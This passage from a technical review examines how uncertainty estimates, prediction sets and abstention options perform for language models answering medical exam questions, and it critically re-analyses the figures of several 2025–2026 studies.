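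That test also suggests using token probabilities, where they are available, to avoid full sets on multiple-choice questions. The Qwen model gave one option a probability above 99% on 69% of the questions, and about a third of those answers were wrong. The correct option therefore had a probability below 1% on nearly a quarter of all questions. Such an option has at least an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 answers (0.99²⁰). With Ke and colleagues' version, the correct option would therefore have been missing from the 20 answers on roughly a fifth of the questions, and every set at a 10% error target would have been full. With token probabilities, the sets at that target averaged 2.51 options, because options with probabilities of 0.5% and 0.001% get different scores even though neither would usually appear in 20 answers. (Random sets would need 3.6 options to reach the same coverage.) The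 average was about 3.0 options at a 5% error target and about 1.9 at 20%.

The strongest current models would meet a 10% error target on MedQA with a single answer, since the best get only about 5% of the questions wrong. A hospital would presumably want a stricter target, such as 2%. But if the model repeats the same wrong answer across samples on more than 2% of the questions, the sampled sets will again grow to include all the answer options.

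### Three larger models at a 90% target

Testoni and Calixto followed Ke and colleagues' method in *Mind the Gap*, with three models of 70 billion parameters. They tested the 870 questions from common specialties and took 320 calibration questions per specialty from a separate part of the same collection. The last column is the share of questions on which the correct option came up at least once in 20 answers:

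| Model | Answers an option needs, out of 20 | Set coverage | Average set size | Accuracy of the most frequent answer | Correct option came up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 7 | 85.5% | 1.08 | 82.7% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 93.8% | 1.18 | 89.7% | 98.3% |
| OpenBioLLM | 4 | 90.1% | 1.40 | 79.9% | 96.2% |

These sets are small enough to use. Compared with giving only its most frequent answer, OpenBioLLM's sets include 40 more options per 100 questions and contain the correct option on 10 more of those questions.

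Llama missed the target in every specialty, with set coverage between 83.3% in infectious diseases and 89.7% in obstetrics and gynaecology. DeepSeek-R1 met it in all six, with coverage from 91.0% in gastroenterology to 96.5% in paediatrics. OpenBioLLM missed it in three, and its lowest coverage was 86.2%, also in infectious diseases. With about 145 questions per specialty, each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so most of the differences between specialties could be chance. Most of the differences between question types could be chance too. OpenBioLLM's 86.7% on definition questions counts as a failure, but the percentages suggest there were only 15 such questions, which would make it 13 out of 15.

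Llama's overall shortfall of 4.5 points is harder to attribute to chance, which would account for about 2.4 points either way with this many calibration and test questions. Testoni and Calixto see the shortfall as a sign of overconfidence and of poor generalisation from the calibration to the test questions. Overconfidence alone can't be the cause, because equal overconfidence on the calibration questions would have raised the threshold to compensate. The two sets of questions must differ in some way, or the program has a fault.

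Llama's training data may have included more of the calibration questions than of the test questions. Its scores on the calibration questions would then be too good, making the threshold too strict. The test questions may instead be harder, but then the other two models should also have fallen short, and DeepSeek-R1 exceeded its target. Part of that excess may come from ties, since scores based on 20 answers move in steps of 0.05. Pooling all the questions, shuffling them and splitting them again would help to find the cause. If Llama's set coverage returned to 90%, the shortfall would be due to a difference between the calibration and test questions.

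The shift from exam questions to hospital patients would be much larger. A threshold set on exam questions doesn't guarantee an error rate for real patients, whose cases are messier and don't come with one correct option among four. A hospital would have to calibrate on its own cases and recalibrate whenever the model or the mix of patients changed.

### Answers that nobody has listed

When a model writes free text, there is no complete list of possible answers, so the set can contain only answers that the model has produced. If the correct answer isn't among them, no threshold can add it to the set.

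Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, start by working out which error targets are achievable at all:

lowest achievable error rate = calibration questions with no correct answer among the samples ÷ (n + 1)

If 12 of 99 calibration questions have no correct sample, the floor is 12%. A hospital that wanted 10% would have to accept a higher error rate or draw more answers per question. For targets above the floor, the method picks the smallest threshold that misses few enough calibration questions, which is at most nine of 99 for a 10% target. The formula slightly understates the floor, because ten questions with no correct sample give exactly 10%, while the threshold rule allows only nine misses. With thousands of calibration questions, this difference hardly matters.

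The study turned MedQA and MedMCQA into open questions and drew 20 answers to each from five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Set coverage met the target or came close when the target was above the floor, but typically fell short when the target was below it. Drawing more answers lowered the floor, but by less and less.

This is more honest than promising 90% regardless, but the way answers were marked is a weak point. As in the tests of word-sequence entropy, an answer counted as correct if its similarity to the reference answer was above a cut-off, normally 0.7 here. The guarantee therefore covers any answer above the cut-off, even if it is wrong.

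Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, keep the target error rate and add an extra label, "everything else", to the set when the correct answer may not have appeared yet. A set with that label always contains the correct answer but gives a doctor little information, so they aim to use the label as rarely as possible. To decide when it is needed, they estimate how much probability the model gives to answers it hasn't produced. The classic estimate is the share of samples whose answer has appeared exactly once. If five of ten sampled answers appeared only once, unseen answers probably hold about half the probability.

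That estimate works when a model's answers vary but fails when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Ten identical wrong answers include no one-offs, so the estimate is zero even though the correct answer is missing. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, tested the estimate on general-knowledge questions and found that it barely predicted which questions lacked a correct sample (AUROC 0.55). A trained detector reached 0.78. At a 90% target, a rule based on the estimate added the extra label to 88% of the questions, compared with 46% for the detector. The comparison favors the detector somewhat, because the estimate-based rule reached 99% coverage and the detector 92%, counting the label as a hit when no sample was correct. Even with the detector, the system adds "or something else" to nearly half its answers, which leaves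 readers a lot of work.

Azizi also trained a program to predict from the question alone whether the correct answer would appear. Set coverage was 65% on all questions and 74% on those that passed this check, still well short of 90%.

### What to do with two diagnoses

A set of two answers is most useful when a test can tell them apart. For the pregnant woman whose superficial thrombophlebitis GPT-4 mistook for deep vein thrombosis, a set with both diagnoses would have pointed the doctor to an ultrasound scan, which can distinguish them. If two diagnoses call for the same treatment, the doctor may not need to choose between them. If the treatments conflict and no quick test can distinguish the diagnoses, the set shows the doctor which diagnoses are possible but doesn't help in choosing one.

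The set also doesn't show how often the model chose each option. With a threshold of 0.80, a 10-10 split and a 16-4 split between B and D both give {B, D}. Showing the doctor the counts with the set would take no extra computation.

A set of two diagnoses also doesn't justify ruling out all others. At a 10% error target, one set in ten lacks the correct diagnosis. That error rate may be acceptable for a rash, but it is far too high to rule out a torn aorta in a patient with sudden, ripping chest pain. Ke and colleagues describe a version that could in principle give a missed emergency more weight than a missed rash, as long as adding options to the set never increases the weighted loss. They tested only the version that weights all misses equally.

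Li, Hu and colleagues cite earlier research in which prediction sets improved people's decisions, but they did not show their sets to clinicians, and neither did Ke and colleagues or Testoni and Calixto. A simpler plan is to have a person check every question whose set has more than one option. This treats set size as a measure of uncertainty, as *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) also does. With Llama's sets in Testoni and Calixto's test, a person would check about 8% of the questions. Roughly another 9% or more would go unchecked even though the only option in the set was wrong.

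## Giving the model an option not to answer

The methods described so far estimate a model's uncertainty from its answers, its probabilities or its stated confidence. A simpler approach is to add a choice such as "I don't know" to the question and see whether the model picks it. Two experiments from 2026 had seemingly conflicting results. The extra choice made models more cautious in one, but in the other it sometimes led them to choose wrong answers more often.

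### An extra option and a missing fact

*Knowing When to Abstain*, from January 2026, introduced a benchmark called MedAbstain. It uses 1,007 MedQA questions with five options and 1,000 questions from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. Each question has four versions:

- the original
- the original plus an option to abstain, at a random position
- the question without its most informative fact, which GPT-4.1-mini identified and deleted
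- the question with both changes

In the runs without worked examples, the original answer stays correct in every version, so an abstention never counts as right.

The models were open ones with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and four versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The researchers measured uncertainty by the size of prediction sets that should contain the correct option 90% of the time. These are MedQA results for six of the 21 models in the main comparison, without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning:

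| Model | Accuracy, original | Set size, original | Set size, option added | Set size, fact removed | Set size, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 1.94 | 2.05 | 2.65 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 2.32 | 2.70 | 2.74 | 3.48 |
| Phi-4 | 69.1% | 2.06 | 2.50 | 2.71 | 3.48 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61.1% | 2.89 | 3.43 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.3% | 3.26 | 4.59 | 3.73 | 4.68 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28.6% | 4.38 | 5.32 | 4.46 | 5.39 |

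The paper's main conclusion is that the abstention option raises uncertainty far more than missing information does. That holds for most of the 21 models here, but not for the four most accurate. GPT-4.1's sets grew by 0.71 options when the fact was missing and by only 0.11 when the abstention option was included. Its accuracy fell to 69% without the fact and to 80% with the abstention option.

For weak models, much of the growth in set size also comes from simply having one more option to include. A model that guesses at random needs sets averaging 4.5 options out of five to reach 90% set coverage, and 5.4 out of six. The smallest Qwen model's sets grew by 0.94, close to this increase of 0.9.

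The comparison of abstention rates has a similar problem, because removing facts can't raise the rate when the model has no option to abstain. The fair comparison is between the two versions that have the option. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 38% of the complete questions and 49% of those with a missing fact, and Qwen2.5 14B abstained on 13% and 21%. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 abstained on less than 4% of the questions in each version.

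The four GPT models abstained on exactly 0% of the questions in every setting, which looks suspicious. GPT-4.1 also has the same accuracy and set sizes, to four decimal places, with and without the missing fact in one set of runs with step-by-step reasoning. One run may appear in the table twice, so these figures need checking.

Larger models didn't reliably abstain more. In the Qwen2.5 family, the abstention rate on complete questions rose from 9% at 0.5 billion parameters to 38% at 7 billion, then fell to 13% at 14 billion. Worked examples made little difference on average, but they changed some models' rates a lot. On questions with a missing fact, they lowered Qwen2.5 7B's rate from 49% to 22% and raised Qwen3 8B's from 13% to 29%. About a quarter of the examples for these questions had "abstain" as the correct answer, so the models may have copied that proportion.

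A small check by human annotators gives a better idea of whether models abstain when they should. The annotators judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of 49 questions with a missing fact. Qwen models abstained on only five of those 38 and on two of the other 11.

### Taking away the correct answer

Another way to test caution is to remove the correct answer and see whether the model rejects the rest. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them. On those 68, DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, OpenAI's o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. The other three models, including GPT-4o, each got 18 to 25 fewer correct.

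Bedi and colleagues take these drops as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. That may partly explain the drops, but the altered question is also harder. A candidate who sees the right answer only has to recognise it as the best option, whereas choosing "none" requires ruling out every other option.

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea on a much larger scale. They tested 17 models on MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical journal JAMA's Clinical Challenges, which describe real, complicated cases and ask what the doctor should do next. They collected more than 2.6 million responses, using 1,200 questions per dataset for the open models and 400 for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They varied the number of wrong options and replaced the correct option with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance".

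Here is how often six of the models chose the correct option when it was there, and "None of the above" when it had taken the correct option's place, with three wrong options each time:

| Model | MedQA, correct option | MedQA, "None of the above" | JAMA, correct option | JAMA, "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 74.0% | 78.5% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 29.8% |
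| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.1% | 41.3% | 67.2% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% | 78.2% | 52.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.8% | 24.3% | 58.7% | 19.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 29.4% | 6.3% | 30.5% | 7.3% |

Guo and colleagues call the gap between the two rates the "humility deficit" and report that it grows with model size. But a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean a less cautious model. On MedQA, the gap is 23 points for the smallest Gemma model and 45 for the largest, even though the largest chose "None of the above" almost four times as often. Guo and colleagues also write that every model did worse on the altered questions, but Llama 3.1 8B did not on MedQA. In their discussion, they write that GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate of all, but in their results it had the highest on the JAMA cases.

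A more serious concern is that the paper doesn't mention a clinician checking whether "None of the above" was correct. In Bedi and colleagues' study, a clinician confirmed it for only 68 of 100 questions, presumably because removing the best option often made another one defensible. If the same share applied here, a flawless doctor would choose "None of the above" on about 68% of the MedQA questions. GPT-5.2 chose it on 65% when all four wrong options were present. The problem is probably worse for the JAMA cases, where the second-best next step may still be reasonable.

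The wording of the option also had a large effect. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about 51% of the time, "I don't know" 25% and "I need assistance" 20%. Guo and colleagues treat the three as equivalent because each avoids a wrong answer, and they attribute the lower rates to an aversion to admitting uncertainty. But the three options differ in meaning. "I don't know" would be false for a model that has worked out the right treatment but can't find it in the list, as would the "insufficient information" option in Tahermazandarani and colleagues' test.

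Finally, they offered models "I don't know" as an option alongside "None of the above". On average, models chose "I don't know" on only 8% of MedMCQA questions, 9% of MedQA questions and 5% of JAMA cases, and chose a wrong option on 63%, 52% and 71% respectively. On the JAMA cases, only four of the 17 models shifted towards "I don't know" as one would expect. Some of the others chose "None of the above" more often, and the rest chose more wrong options.

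The abstract's claim that merely including "I don't know" as an option increases wrong choices is therefore too general. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, its wrong choices rose by three points on the JAMA cases and fell by two on MedQA. When it reasoned step by step, they fell by six on the JAMA cases and rose by seven on MedQA. With 400 questions and randomly sampled answers, the smaller changes could easily be due to chance. The clearest increases, of 10 to 30 points, came from four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters when they reasoned step by step on the exam questions. The same four models made fewer wrong choices when they answered directly.

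### How both results can be true

The two experiments measured different things. *Knowing When to Abstain* reports abstentions and set sizes, and Guo and colleagues focus on wrong choices. Subtracting the right answers and the abstentions from 100% gives the share of wrong choices in the MedAbstain results too. These are for complete MedQA questions:

| Model | Wrong, no abstention option | Wrong, option added | Abstained |
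|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.7% | 23.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38.9% | 32.1% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 28.7% | 2.7% |
| Phi-4 | 30.9% | 31.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.9% | 20.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.0% | 59.0% | 0% |

The option not to answer reduced errors in the models that used it. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 38% of the questions, which lowered its error rate by 22 percentage points, or about half, but also lowered its share of correct answers by 16 points. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random would have lowered them by about 17 and 21 points, so the model was only moderately good at abstaining on the questions it would have got wrong.

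In the models that hardly used the option, wrong choices stayed about the same or rose, as they did for some of Guo and colleagues' models. GPT-4.1-nano's 13-point increase may not be real, though. If the program counted the model's abstentions as wrong answers, that would explain both the increase and the count of zero abstentions.

The original answer options also differed. In MedAbstain, the list always included the correct answer, and the models had no way to abstain until the new option was added. Guo and colleagues added "I don't know" to lists that lacked the correct answer but already included "None of the above", which was the right choice. A model that could rule out the other answers therefore had no reason to choose "I don't know".

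The instructions also differed in how they treated abstention. MedAbstain's prompt told models that only one option was correct and asked for their "best effort" to select it, without mentioning abstention. That would discourage many people from abstaining. Guo and colleagues' prompt explained when to choose each of the two options for not answering.

The number of options also matters. MedAbstain increased it from five to six, and Guo and colleagues increased it from four to five. In other tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" on 84% of the JAMA cases when there was one wrong option, but on only 51% when there were three. The rate expected from random guessing would also fall, from 50% to 25%.

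It is unclear whether an abstention option reduces errors in strong models. A test would have to give the same models the same questions with and without the correct answer among the choices, add one abstention option at a time in several wordings, and count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. It would also need models newer than GPT-5.2, which may do better, since GPT-5.5 recognised 68% of the cases on MetaMedQA where the correct answer was missing.

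### Whether reasoning makes models abstain less

Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) tested models on AbstentionBench, a benchmark that covers many fields. They found that reasoning models do badly on unanswerable questions and that reasoning can make models less likely to abstain. *Knowing When to Abstain* reports that Qwen models are also slightly less likely to abstain in "thinking" mode.

That medical result may come from comparing mismatched runs. Qwen3 14B's accuracy with thinking on is 55.7%, exactly halfway between its 47.8% without worked examples and 63.6% with them, and several other entries fit the same pattern. The figures for thinking on therefore seem to average runs with and without examples, while the figures for thinking off come only from runs without them. If so, the comparison mostly measures the effect of the examples.

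Reasoning helped, however, when the correct answer was missing from the options. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning raised the rate of choosing "None of the above" by an average of 8.5 percentage points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the JAMA cases. In Bedi and colleagues' test, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the fewest correct answers. This is possibly because a model can reach "none of these" by ruling out each option in turn, a task that suits reasoning. When a fact is missing, more reasoning gives the model more chances to guess.

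### When abstaining is the mistake

Most hospital cases are incomplete, so a detector that abstained on every incomplete case would be of little use there. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell when they have enough information. It uses 16 clinical scores, such as CHADS2, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation. CHADS2 gives two points for an earlier stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older. A total of two or more means high risk.

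If a patient has had a stroke, the risk is high whatever the missing blood pressure reading would show. If a patient has high blood pressure, nobody has tested for diabetes and the other items are absent, the total could be one or two. In general, the model should work out the lowest and highest totals that the missing items allow:

- lowest total ≥ threshold: the patient meets the criterion
- highest total < threshold: the patient doesn't meet it
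- lowest total < threshold ≤ highest total: nobody can tell yet

A physician wrote 188 cases, and the researchers tested each model only on scores that it had explained correctly. With complete information, all eight models got at least 95% right. The table gives accuracy on the incomplete cases, first with a plain prompt and then with a cautious one that asks for reasoning and recommends "Unable to determine" in case of doubt:

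| Model | Enough information, plain | Not enough, plain | Enough information, cautious | Not enough, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 9% | 83% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 58% | 77% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 53% | 98% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 60% | 95% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 83% | 64% | 74% | 75% |

Deciding too early was the more common failure. In about three-quarters of the errors that the physician classified, the model assumed a plausible value for a missing item and then calculated the score as if that value were known. In another 17%, it treated the missing item as a reason to abstain or to assume the worse result. Having the models check their own answers didn't help.

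Watanabe and colleagues describe a trade-off between deciding too early and abstaining too often. Llama 4 Maverick shows this trade-off, but Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 improved on the undecidable cases without getting worse on the others. The correlation supporting the trade-off is also weak (−0.35, p = 0.097). With around 60 cases per condition, differences of a few points are uncertain.

### Detecting an unclear question before answering

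Abstention is more useful if the system can ask for what is missing. In Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), *Mind the Ambiguity*, a small classifier reads the model's internal state after the question and before the answer. GPT-4o rewrote clear exam questions to make them vague, for example by leaving out clinical details, and the classifier learned to separate the two versions. Its score is:

ambiguity = σ(w · a + b)

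Here, a is the list of numbers that represents the question at one layer of the model, w and b are learned from examples, and σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.5, the system asks the user for more information. In one example, a question about a red, itchy rash scored 0.82. The user then added details, including that the rash had appeared the previous day after contact with a new scented lotion, and the score fell to 0.39.

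On MedQA questions, the classifier had AUROCs between 0.989 and nearly 1 across four open models, while semantic entropy scored between 0.45 and 0.61. The classifier took about a second per question, compared with 10 to 26 seconds for semantic entropy. These AUROCs measure how well a score separates vague questions from clear ones, not wrong answers from right ones, and a model can still answer a clear question wrongly.

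Scores this close to 1 are also suspicious. GPT-4o wrote all the vague questions and none of the clear ones, so the classifier may partly be detecting GPT-4o's style. Vague questions from real patients would be a better test.

Liu and colleagues also report that asking for clarification raised accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points. But every question in that test was vague, and the program replaced each flagged question with its clear original. A detector that flagged everything would have triggered every replacement. The result therefore shows that clear questions are easier to answer, but it doesn't show that the classifier can identify which questions need clarification.

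### Looking up terms after an abstention

Instead of asking the user, a system can consult a reference work. Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, a collaboration between the Indian Institute of Technology Jammu and Microsoft Research, use abstention as the trigger:

1. The model writes out its reasoning about all the options without choosing one.
2. It judges each option separately as true, false or unknown, using only that reasoning.
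3. If any option is unknown, a program looks it up in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical terms, and retrieves definitions and synonyms.
4. The model judges all the options again with the definitions at hand.

They tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 1,000 questions each from MedQA and MedReason, another collection of medical questions. The whole project cost about $20 in fees to the model providers. These are the shares of options that the models judged correctly:

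| Model and dataset | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning | After the lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MedReason | 87.8% | 92.0% | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MedReason | 84.3% | 91.1% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.5, MedQA | 95.1% | 97.4% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MedQA | 86.9% | 94.2% | 96.0% |

With four options per question, calling every option false would score 75%. Accuracy on whole questions rose from 82.9% to 92.5% between steps 2 and 4. The abstract attributes this increase to both models, but it appears to apply only to GPT-5.5 on MedReason.

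The gains are larger than the procedure, as described, could produce. On MedReason, GPT-5.5 marked 95 options as unknown, so at most 95 questions could have gone to the lookup, yet 96 more questions were answered correctly. DeepSeek-R1 marked 14 options as unknown, so at most 56 options could have been judged again, yet about 92 more options were correct afterwards.

Either more questions went through step 4 than the rule allows, or the figures are wrong. The printed prompt for step 4 also includes an instruction to compare all the options and a statement that exactly one is correct. Step 2 included neither, and this difference alone could account for many of the corrections. When Ranjan and colleagues repeated the judgement without definitions on 100 questions, only one more option came out right. This would suggest that the definitions caused the corrections if the test used the same prompt,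 but the paper doesn't make clear whether it did.

The definitions may have mattered less than the totals suggest. GPT-5.5 referred to them in only 14 of the 59 cases where it resolved an unknown option after a relevant lookup. For "left lateral", an X-ray position, the program returned a dental term, and the model answered correctly without using it. Some of the remaining errors were on questions about treatment, and SNOMED CT defines terms but does not recommend treatments.

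Using abstention to trigger a second look also misses most errors. After step 2, GPT-5.5 had failed to judge about 320 of the MedReason options correctly. It had marked 95 as unknown and given wrong verdicts on the other 225. Under the rule as described, those wrong verdicts get a second look only if the model marked another option in the same question as unknown.

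## When every repeated answer is the same and wrong

Methods that look for disagreement have nothing to measure when a model gives the same answer every time. Wang and colleagues built ProbeGuard, released in October 2026, for those cases. It runs on top of a question-answering system that Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Conflict to Consensus*. That system works in rounds:

1. A model answers the question eight times and explains each answer.
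2. If all eight answers agree, the system returns that answer and stops.
3. If they differ, the model writes search queries about the disputed points, and a program retrieves medical documents.
4. The model answers eight more times with the documents and its earlier answers in view. The cycle repeats for up to eight rounds.

Wu, Tang and colleagues assume that a model with enough knowledge will give consistent answers and that conflicting answers show where evidence is missing. On seven medical tests, their system was on average 6.8 points more accurate than the model alone. But when the first eight answers agree, the system doesn't look anything up, so if all eight are wrong, the user gets the wrong answer.

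### A hundred unanimous mistakes

The 100 shared errors among 746 unanimous MedQA answers came from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues ran the same count on three other sets, including the medicine questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

| Dataset | Questions with eight identical first answers | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
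| MMLU-Pro medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

The system seems to have got about 22% of all MedQA questions wrong, so these 100 would be roughly a third of its errors.

All 746 questions have zero entropy, so whatever the cut-off, the system either answers them all and gets 100 wrong, or sends them all to a clinician. The same is true of any other score computed from the votes.

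The MedXpertQA figure is partly due to the filters Zuo and colleagues used to make the dataset difficult. These filters removed many of the questions on which a unanimous answer would be right.

Some of the 100 MedQA errors may be faults in the answer key. If 2% of the 746 questions had a wrong key and the model had answered them correctly, they would account for 15 of the 100. In other cases, the model's repeated answer may depend on the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 science questions, GPT-4.1's most frequent answer had the same content after the shuffle on only 56% of them. Wang and colleagues don't report shuffling the options, although it would take fewer resources than the searches described below.

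### The record of earlier rounds

ProbeGuard's first signal is how the vote changed between rounds. If the leading option gets four, then six, then eight of eight votes over three rounds, its average agreement is (0.5 + 0.75 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.75. Other features measure how often the lead changed, how long a minority answer kept at least one vote, and how many of the retrieved documents had appeared in earlier rounds. A logistic regression fitted on graded answers combines 34 such features, including a few from the explanations, into one score.

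The number of rounds needed to reach agreement helps indicate whether an answer is wrong. Answers were wrong 13.4% of the time when they agreed immediately, and 58.2% of the time when agreement took until the fourth round. This may be partly because the prompt for later rounds includes an instruction to answer "towards lower entropy", which amounts to an instruction to agree.

These are the results on all questions, unanimous or not. The last three columns give the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better:

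| Score | MedQA AUROC | MMLU-Pro AUROC | MedMCQA AUROC | MedQA area | MMLU-Pro area | MedMCQA area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the last round | 0.512 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.221 | 0.300 | 0.330 |
| Entropy of the first eight answers | 0.681 | 0.703 | 0.641 | 0.154 | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| ProbeGuard's combined features | 0.696 | 0.704 | 0.659 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.234 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the rise from chance to 0.696, but almost any score would beat the last vote. The system stops as soon as the answers agree, so that vote is unanimous on every question that ended in agreement. A fairer comparison is with the entropy of the first eight answers, which needs neither later rounds nor marked answers. ProbeGuard improves on this entropy by 0.015 on MedQA and by 0.001 on MMLU-Pro, where entropy has the better area under the curve.

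Even that gain doesn't seem to come from the record of the rounds. Without the features based on explanations, the AUROC fell to 0.682 on MedQA, level with plain entropy, and to 0.674 on MMLU-Pro, below plain entropy. Leaving out any other group of features made almost no difference. With a different type of classifier, the full score dropped to 0.644 on MedQA, also worse than entropy. The gain was larger with Llama 3.1 8B (0.825 against 0.790 on MedQA), so the record may help some models more than others.

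On the 746 unanimous questions, the system stopped after one round and retrieved nothing, so ProbeGuard has no record to use and needs other signals.

### Whether the explanations support one another

The second signal compares the eight explanations for a unanimous answer. Wang and colleagues expect a model that has learned the correct answer to cite the same mechanism in each explanation, and a model that repeats a misconception to fabricate a different justification each time.

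A program takes the last five sentences of each explanation and keeps up to three that contain a cue such as "therefore" or "most likely". An entailment model then estimates how probable it is that each conclusion implies each of the others. For each pair, the score uses the weaker direction, and it averages the 28 pairs:

support = average of min(P(i implies j), P(j implies i))

If one conclusion implies another with probability 0.9 but the reverse probability is 0.3, the pair scores 0.3. Wang and colleagues call this measure "rationale semantic entropy", although it isn't an entropy and rises when the explanations agree.

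Among unanimous answers, its AUROC was 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on MMLU-Pro, which is better than the votes can do but still weak. The extracted sentences may be part of the problem. In Wang and colleagues' printed example, the program extracts a sentence calling option C the most accurate description of what a certain antibody does. This restates the answer without giving a reason, so the score may partly measure how similarly the model words its conclusions.

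A misconception can also come with its own standard explanation. In one case, described below, all eight explanations gave the same wrong reason. Explanations can also differ when the answer is right. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) illustrates this with three copies of a model that all correctly recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. Atropine blocks the receptors through which the vagus nerve slows the heart, but only one copy gives this explanation. Another claims that the drug stimulates a different receptor, and the third that it blocks an enzyme. Because the explanations disagree, the support score would be low even though the answer is right.

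Letting the copies debate can hide such differences. In a test on 500 MedQA questions with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, Wang and Yang found that one round of debate cut the share of compared explanation steps that contradicted each other from 10.4% to 3.5%, but the explanations became slightly less similar in meaning (0.787, down from 0.801). The drop in contradictions is uncertain because 15% of the questions had no majority answer after the debate and were excluded from the comparison.

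### Searching for evidence against the answer

The third signal is a challenge to the unanimous answer:

1. The model writes two to four search queries for evidence that could contradict the answer.
2. A program retrieves up to eight documents.
3. The model answers eight more times with these documents in view. The prompt asks it to re-examine the answer but not to change it "unless the evidence genuinely warrants it".
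4. The score is the share of the eight new answers that keep the original choice.

One case describes a patient who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke and develops a fever, a cough with pus and a new shadow on the lung. The model answered *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital, all eight times, and its explanations never took the week in hospital into account. It then wrote search queries about hospital-acquired pneumonia and *Staphylococcus aureus*. When it answered again with the retrieved documents, it chose *Staphylococcus aureus*, the answer in the key, all eight times.

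Across MedQA, MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the majority abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. To find out what caused the changes, Wang and colleagues repeated the MedQA test with parts of the challenge removed or replaced:

| Instruction | Documents | Wrong answers abandoned | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Counter-evidence | 14.0% | 4.2% |
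| Challenge | None | 0% | 0% |
| Challenge | From other questions | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Neutral | Counter-evidence | 12.0% | 3.6% |

These controls are the best part of the study because they show that the content of the documents made the difference. Models often change their answers when questioned, but here the challenge alone had no effect, and unrelated documents had almost none.

Most wrong answers don't change, though. On MedQA, the majority answer changed for 14 of the 100 wrong answers and about 27 of the 646 right ones, so about two-thirds of the changed answers had been right. Withholding all of them would reduce the error rate among the remaining answers only from 13.4% to 12.2%. Replacing them with the new answers would lose about 27 right answers and gain at most 14.

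The share of answers kept is more informative than whether the majority changed. Its AUROC on the unanimous answers was 0.642 on MedQA, 0.638 on MMLU-Pro and 0.729 on MedMCQA. Adding the support score raised the AUROC to 0.685 on MedQA and 0.688 on MMLU-Pro.

However, a score that needs much less computation does nearly as well on MedQA. The average log-probability of the model's tokens, which requires no searches or new answers, had an AUROC of 0.680 on the same unanimous answers. It is useful only within this group, because its AUROC on all MedQA questions together was 0.400, worse than guessing. Combining it with the other two signals gave 0.730, which suggests that the challenge adds some information. But a hospital that can read token probabilities would get most of the benefit without the challenge, which took a median of 114 seconds per question on top of the 72 seconds for the original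 answer.

In the pneumonia case, the model wrote a query about *Staphylococcus aureus* in hospital-acquired pneumonia, so it evidently had the relevant knowledge and hadn't used it. This suggests that the challenge can catch errors a model makes despite having the knowledge to avoid them. *HACK* (2025) separates such confident errors from those a model makes because it lacks the fact, and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that the same confident errors recur across settings. A model that lacks the fact may not know what to search for, which could be why so many wrong answers survive the challenge.

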